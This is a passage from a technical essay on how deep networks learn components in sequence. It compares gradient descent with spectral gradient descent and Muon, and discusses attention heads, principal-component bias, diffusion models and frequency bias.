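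At a step size of 0.3, for example, the strength of the strongest mode would alternate between about 2.14 and 5.19 instead of settling at 4, while the two weaker modes would still converge. Solving the two-layer equations shows that this two-step cycle is stable only up to a step size of about 0.309. Larger step sizes produce longer cycles and then chaos, and above 0.5 the strongest mode diverges. The second mode would begin to oscillate only at 0.5, so no step size makes both modes oscillate without the first diverging.

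Ghosh and colleagues chose closer singular values, 10, 9.5 and 9, for a three-layer network. The corresponding step-size limits are 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356, so small increases in the step size could make one, two or all three modes oscillate.

With large steps, the modes are still learned in the same order, but their growth rates are closer together. While a two-layer mode is small, one step multiplies its strength by $(1+\eta s)^2$. At a step size of 0.3, the growth rates in the running example are 5.3, 3.1 and 1.7, compared with 8, 4 and 2 under gradient flow.

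Oscillation also balances the layers. Finite steps shrink the gap $w_2^2 - w_1^2$ only while some error remains. With small steps, the error soon vanishes and the gap stops changing, but if the mode keeps oscillating, the error persists and the gap shrinks towards zero. Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of this for deeper networks with small enough initial weights and a range of step sizes above the limit. Balanced weights have the lowest curvature of all exact fits, so large steps move the network to the flattest minimum.

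These theorems require aligned weights and describe what happens around the minimum after the network has learned its modes. They do not show that random weights align as well under large steps as under small ones. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that nonlinear networks behave differently. A linear network has no poor local minima to jump between, so it keeps oscillating within one valley, whereas a nonlinear network can jump into a flatter valley and settle there.

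### Spectral gradient descent

Muon is a recent optimizer used to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. It approximately replaces every nonzero singular value of each weight matrix's gradient with 1, so that the update has roughly the same size in every direction. Spectral gradient descent does this exactly and leaves out Muon's momentum, which makes it easier to analyze.

The change removes the cause of the plateaus. In a two-layer network, the first layer's gradient contains the singular value $w_2(s-w_2w_1)$ for each mode, which is tiny while $w_2$ is tiny. Spectral gradient descent replaces it with 1. In the limit of small steps, both weights then grow at speed 1 until the network has learned the mode. From vanishingly small weights this gives

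$$w_1 = w_2 = \min(t, \sqrt{s}), \qquad a(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves that, for whitened inputs and aligned initial weights, Muon learns a component with singular value $s$ in time $\sqrt{s}$. Components with smaller singular values are therefore learned first, the reverse of the order under gradient flow. The paper credits the result to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues.

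| Singular value | Gradient flow, half-learning time | Spectral flow, half-learning time | Spectral flow, fully learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

All three modes have strength 1 at $t = 1$, when the weakest is fully learned. The strengths are 2, 2 and 1 at $t = 1.41$, and 4, 2 and 1 at $t = 2$. The loss starts at 10.5 and falls to 5, 2 and 0 at these three times, without a plateau. The product of the weights has full rank from the beginning, so it never passes through the low-rank fits that occur under gradient flow.

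The times in the two columns are not directly comparable, because a unit of time corresponds to different amounts of movement under the two methods, but the order in which the modes are learned does not depend on the units. Unlike the half-learning times of gradient flow, the spectral times hardly depend on the initial weights. Starting at $a_0 = 0.001$ shortens each of them by only 0.03. With $L$ layers, the same argument gives $a(t) = \min(t^L, s)$ and a learning time of $s^{1/L}$, which is 1.59, 1.26 and 1 for the three modes at depth 3.

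The reversal removes the benefit of early stopping in the noisy version of the running example, where the weakest mode is noise. By $t = 1$, spectral flow has fitted all of the noise but only a quarter of the strongest signal mode. Its test loss falls steadily until the end of training, when it reaches 0.5. With early stopping, gradient flow in the same network reached 0.018.

The assumption of aligned weights is harder to justify here than for gradient flow. Dragutinović and colleagues appeal to silent alignment, but this happens under gradient descent because the strongest direction outgrows the others. They note in their analysis of attention that spectral descent grows all directions equally, so the weights do not align this way. Their simulation with 100 hidden units and small random weights still followed the predicted curves closely.

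Finite steps cause another departure from the theory. When the network has almost learned a mode, spectral gradient descent still takes a full-sized step in response to the tiny remaining error. The mode strength then oscillates around its target, and adding momentum did not stop the oscillations in the simulations.

### What networks lose by learning everything at once

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the change in order affects what a network learns. One experiment used a linear network with seven input domains and seven output domains, all connected through a shared hidden layer. Every pair of domains had the same task, which was to translate four symbols into four fixed vectors, but each input domain encoded the symbols differently. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

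With stochastic gradient descent, the network answered all 49 pairs correctly, and its hidden layer had a final rank of about 4, the rank of the underlying task. With spectral gradient descent, the network fitted the 14 training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

Earlier work by Saxe and colleagues suggests why. Under gradient descent, a hidden representation grows faster if more pairs of domains use it, because the pairs' gradients add up. A shared representation therefore outgrows separate ones. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by learning every direction at the same speed. This argument explains the result but doesn't prove it, since Dragutinović and colleagues did not derive how the spectral solution generalizes.

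They found a similar difference between Muon and stochastic gradient descent in a small transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer. The transformer learned to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, $-1$ or $-3$, and they tested it on steps of $-2$. It continued these new sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but did poorly when trained with Muon.

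Sequential learning can help or hurt. In another experiment, a small convolutional network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and one pixel in each training image also revealed the digit. When the pixel was dim, stochastic gradient descent was better than Muon at learning to recognize digits without the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, Muon did better. A brighter pixel is a stronger feature, so these results fit the idea that gradient descent learns the stronger feature first while Muon learns both together.

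The comparison with linear networks is looser here than in the experiment with domains. Dragutinović and colleagues assumed that the strengths of the digit and the pixel follow curves like those of two modes, and used these curves to predict accuracy on images where the digit and the pixel disagreed. The measured accuracies had a similar shape, but this does not test the timeline quantitatively.

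### Attention heads and other architectures

The attention heads in a transformer compute how strongly each position in a sequence draws on the others. Linear attention leaves out the softmax that normally turns these strengths into proportions. This makes it possible to prove a version of the timeline for a network that is not linear in its input.

The task is to infer a linear rule from examples within the sequence. The network receives $N$ inputs together with their outputs under a random rule, and has to apply the rule to a new input. Suppose the inputs have variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ along perpendicular directions, and the model has $D$ heads. Each head has a value weight, a key vector and a query vector, and the last two are aligned with one input direction. If all three start at the same small size $\epsilon$, they stay equal. For long sequences, their common size $v$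 obeys

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2\left(\lambda^2 - \lambda^3v^3\right).$$

Three factors multiply each other, so the equation resembles the one for a three-layer linear network, with $\lambda^2$ in place of $s$ during the initial growth. The network learns each head after a wait of about $1/(\lambda^2\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and variances $\lambda$ of 4, 2 and 1, the waits are 0.63, 2.5 and 10. Because the variance is squared, the heads are further apart in time than modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 would be.

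Dragutinović and colleagues prove this under the alignment assumption, building on an earlier analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who argued that small random heads align with the input directions by themselves. Dragutinović and colleagues also prove that spectral flow grows all the heads at the same speed, with $v^3 = \min(t^3, 1/\lambda)$. The heads then finish at times 0.63, 0.79 and 1. The high-variance direction still finishes first because spectral flow completes the smallest final weights first, and in this task those belong to the directions with the most variance.

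Only partial results exist for ordinary transformers. In 2023, Boix-Adserà and colleagues reported that the rank of the change in a transformer's weights increases gradually during training. Their proof assumes small initial weights and diagonal weight matrices, which makes it close to the linear theory, but their experiments also showed the effect in transformers without those restrictions.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham proposed a broader theory in 2026 that covers fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks trained by gradient descent. In all of them, a network with few active units can sit at a saddle of a larger network, and training can move from one such saddle to the next as more units become active. The kind of solution that comes first depends on the architecture. Linear networks add rank, ReLU networks add kinks to their output, and attention models add heads.

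This theory extends the saddle-to-saddle picture, but not the half-learning times, to nonlinear networks, because a ReLU network has no fixed set of singular values that determines when each kink appears. The saddle-to-saddle pattern also depends on the initial weights, as the staircase does in linear networks, and with standard initial weights the loss can fall smoothly.

### Principal-component bias

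The most direct attempt to find the timeline in ordinary image classifiers starts from a different theory. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, studied deep linear networks with very wide hidden layers and random initial weights of ordinary size. They proved that for the early part of training, the product of the weights behaves like a one-layer model that runs $L$ times faster. In a direction with input variance $\lambda$, the share of the optimal weight that the network still has to learn shrinks as

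$$(1 - \eta L\lambda)^t ,$$

where $t$ counts steps. The network approaches its final weights fastest along the principal components with the most variance, whatever the labels are. Hacohen and Weinshall call this principal-component bias.

The result is a theorem about the lazy regime, not the sequential timeline. Training from standard initial weights therefore has no plateaus. The order in which components are learned also depends only on the variance of the inputs, not on their correlation with the outputs.

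Hacohen and Weinshall first tested the prediction on linear networks. They trained ten five-layer networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, and ten linear convolutional networks on all ten classes of CIFAR-10. The weights converged faster along the leading principal components, and the differences between networks also disappeared faster there. When they whitened the photographs, the weights no longer converged faster along any direction. These experiments support the theorem outside its strict assumptions, since the hidden layers were narrower than the 3,072-dimensional input and the main runs used a classification loss and stochastic gradient descent.

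Another experiment by Hacohen and Weinshall distinguishes the two theories. Their two-layer linear networks fitted shuffled labels more slowly than true ones, but after whitening they fitted both at the same speed. Lampinen and Ganguli's theory predicts that a network with small initial weights should still learn true labels sooner after whitening. The equal speeds therefore suggest that Hacohen and Weinshall's networks were lazy.

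### Principal components in nonlinear classifiers

A nonlinear classifier has no product matrix, so Hacohen and Weinshall used indirect measures. They trained 100 small VGG-type convolutional networks on five classes of small mammals from CIFAR-100. During training, they tested the networks on images reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. Accuracy with 1 or 10 components peaked after a few passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy with 100 or 1,000 kept rising for longer. The networks apparently relied on the leading components early and used more of the others later.

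They also measured the order in which networks learn individual images. An image's accessibility is the fraction of times it is classified correctly across many networks and all stages of training, so images learned early score high. An image's accessibility in linear networks correlated at 0.85 with its accessibility in convolutional networks.

For the cats and dogs, the number of principal components a linear classifier needs before it recognizes an image correlated at $-0.93$ with the image's accessibility in 100 nonlinear networks. The networks therefore tended to learn an image earlier if a few leading components were enough to classify it.

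Correlations could also arise because some images are easy for any method. Whitening the data is a stronger test because it removes the differences in variance between principal components. Hacohen and Weinshall compared the learning orders of two independently trained groups of ten networks, with and without whitening. For linear networks, the agreement between the groups collapsed after whitening. For the much larger VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, it fell only slightly over the whole data set, but by about half among the 20% of images that the networks learned fastest.

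Input variance therefore only partly determines the early order of learning in these networks. The results for nonlinear networks resemble the one-layer law early in training. This work does not test whether the networks pass through saddles or learn singular modes one at a time, and it provides little information about the half-learning times.

Hacohen and Weinshall also altered CIFAR-10 images to see when early stopping helps. Amplifying the weakest 1.5% of the principal components tenfold made early stopping more useful, while amplifying the strongest 1.5% made it less useful. If the weak components contain mostly noise, both results follow from the network learning the strong components first, whether through lazy or sequential dynamics.

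### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. During training, a network predicts the original image from a noisy copy. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves for how both the weights of linear networks and the distribution of generated images change during this training.

The formulas for aligned inputs apply to this task. Suppose the data have variance $v$ along one principal direction and the added noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Along that principal direction, the noisy input has variance $v + \sigma^2$, its correlation with the original is $v$, and the best linear denoiser multiplies the input by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$.

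A one-layer denoiser learns a direction of variance $v$ at a rate proportional to $v + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, so noise makes it learn weak directions at similar rates. With two layers, the rate is proportional to $v$ at any noise level. When $\sigma^2 = 1$, a one-layer denoiser learns a direction of variance 4 about 5 times as fast as one of variance 0.04, while a two-layer denoiser learns it 100 times as fast.

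Generating an image involves denoisers for many noise levels, so Wang and Pehlevan measured when the generated images acquire the right amount of variation along each direction. They defined a direction's emergence time as when its generated variance reaches the geometric mean of its initial and final values. In both the one-layer and two-layer theories, this time is roughly proportional to $1/v$, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. Stopping training early would therefore give images with correct overall shapes but faulty details.

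They then trained nonlinear networks and fitted emergence times to a power law, $v^{-\alpha}$. The linear theory predicts an exponent $\alpha$ of about 1.

| Network and data | Measured exponent | Delay for a tenth of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Gaussian data, 256 dimensions | 1.08 | 12 times |
| Fully connected, Gaussian data, 512 dimensions | 1.05 (rising), 1.13 (falling) | 11 and 13 times |
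| Fully connected, photographs of faces | 0.48 (rising), 0.35 (falling) | 3.0 and 2.2 times |
| Convolutional U-Net, photographs of faces | about 0 | none |

A direction is "rising" if the generated variance along it has to grow during training, and "falling" if that variance has to shrink.

For Gaussian data, the measurements fit the linear theory quantitatively, even though the networks were nonlinear and started from ordinary weights. For faces, the order remains and the power law fits well, but the exponent is less than half the predicted one. The exponent for directions whose variance rises is also based on only 57 directions. The other 2,914 directions in the fit start with too much variance, so the network has to remove random variation from them instead of learning a component from near zero. Wang and Pehlevan left out directions whose initial variance was within a factor of two of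 the target, because they could not time these reliably.

An exponent near 1 is expected for both one-layer and two-layer denoisers, so it would not by itself demonstrate sequential learning. The experiments support the claim that variance sets the order of learning in fully connected diffusion models, but they do not identify which of the two mechanisms is responsible.

The convolutional result is direct evidence against a universal order. Wang and Pehlevan trained a U-Net, the standard convolutional architecture for generating images, and it learned all the rising directions at nearly the same time. The falling directions also moved together, but later. Early in training, the U-Net's images contained locally coherent patches, whereas the fully connected network's images showed blurred faces.

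Wang and Pehlevan suggest that small filters are responsible, because each filter affects many directions of the image at once. In their simulations of linear networks with local filters, smaller filters weakened the relation between variance and emergence time and sometimes reversed it. Convolutional networks with 4 channels learned more slowly and in a clearer order than networks with 128 channels, which learned almost all directions together. Wang and Pehlevan do not have a complete theory of either effect.

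### Frequency and complexity instead of variance

Other accounts explain the order of learning by the function the network has to learn. In one of them, known as spectral or frequency bias, networks first learn functions that vary slowly across the input space and add fine detail later. Unlike in principal-component bias, the order depends on the labels, so two data sets with the same images but different labels could have different learning orders.

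Natural images make the two accounts hard to separate, because their leading principal components are mostly smooth patterns. Hacohen and Weinshall tried to separate them with a measure based on the labels of each image's nearest neighbours. If most of the neighbours share the image's label, a slowly varying function can classify the image, and frequency bias predicts that the network will learn it early.

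This measure correlated with accessibility at only 0.44 to 0.51 on three smaller data sets, and at 0.01 on 20 ImageNet classes, when images were compared pixel by pixel. Frequency in pixel space therefore explains the learning order poorly. The correlations rose to between 0.54 and 0.85 when images were compared by the activity of the network's last hidden layer. This second comparison is less informative about the cause, because training itself shapes that layer and tends to place images with the same label close together.

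Variance cannot fully explain the learning order in nonlinear networks either, since much of that order remained after whitening. Hacohen and Weinshall suggest that the principal components dominate early and that other influences, possibly including frequency, take over later. Their data are consistent with this but do not identify the later influences.

In some nonlinear tasks, the inputs have equal variance in every direction, so variance can't explain the order of learning. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) studied such a case with two-layer networks and targets that depend on only a few of many inputs. When the target is $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, a network can first detect $x_1$, then use it to find $x_2$, and then use both to find $x_3$. Learning $x_1x_2x_3$ alone takes far longer when there are many irrelevant inputs, because the network has to find all three relevant ones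 at once.

They measured this difficulty by the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover in one step, which is 1 for the first target and 3 for the second. For a restricted class of targets with Gaussian inputs, and a modified training procedure, they proved that the network learns the relevant inputs in stages, with a saddle before each stage. This nonlinear network has plateaus like those of the linear case, but the structure of the target determines the order of learning, and the inputs have no principal components to rank.
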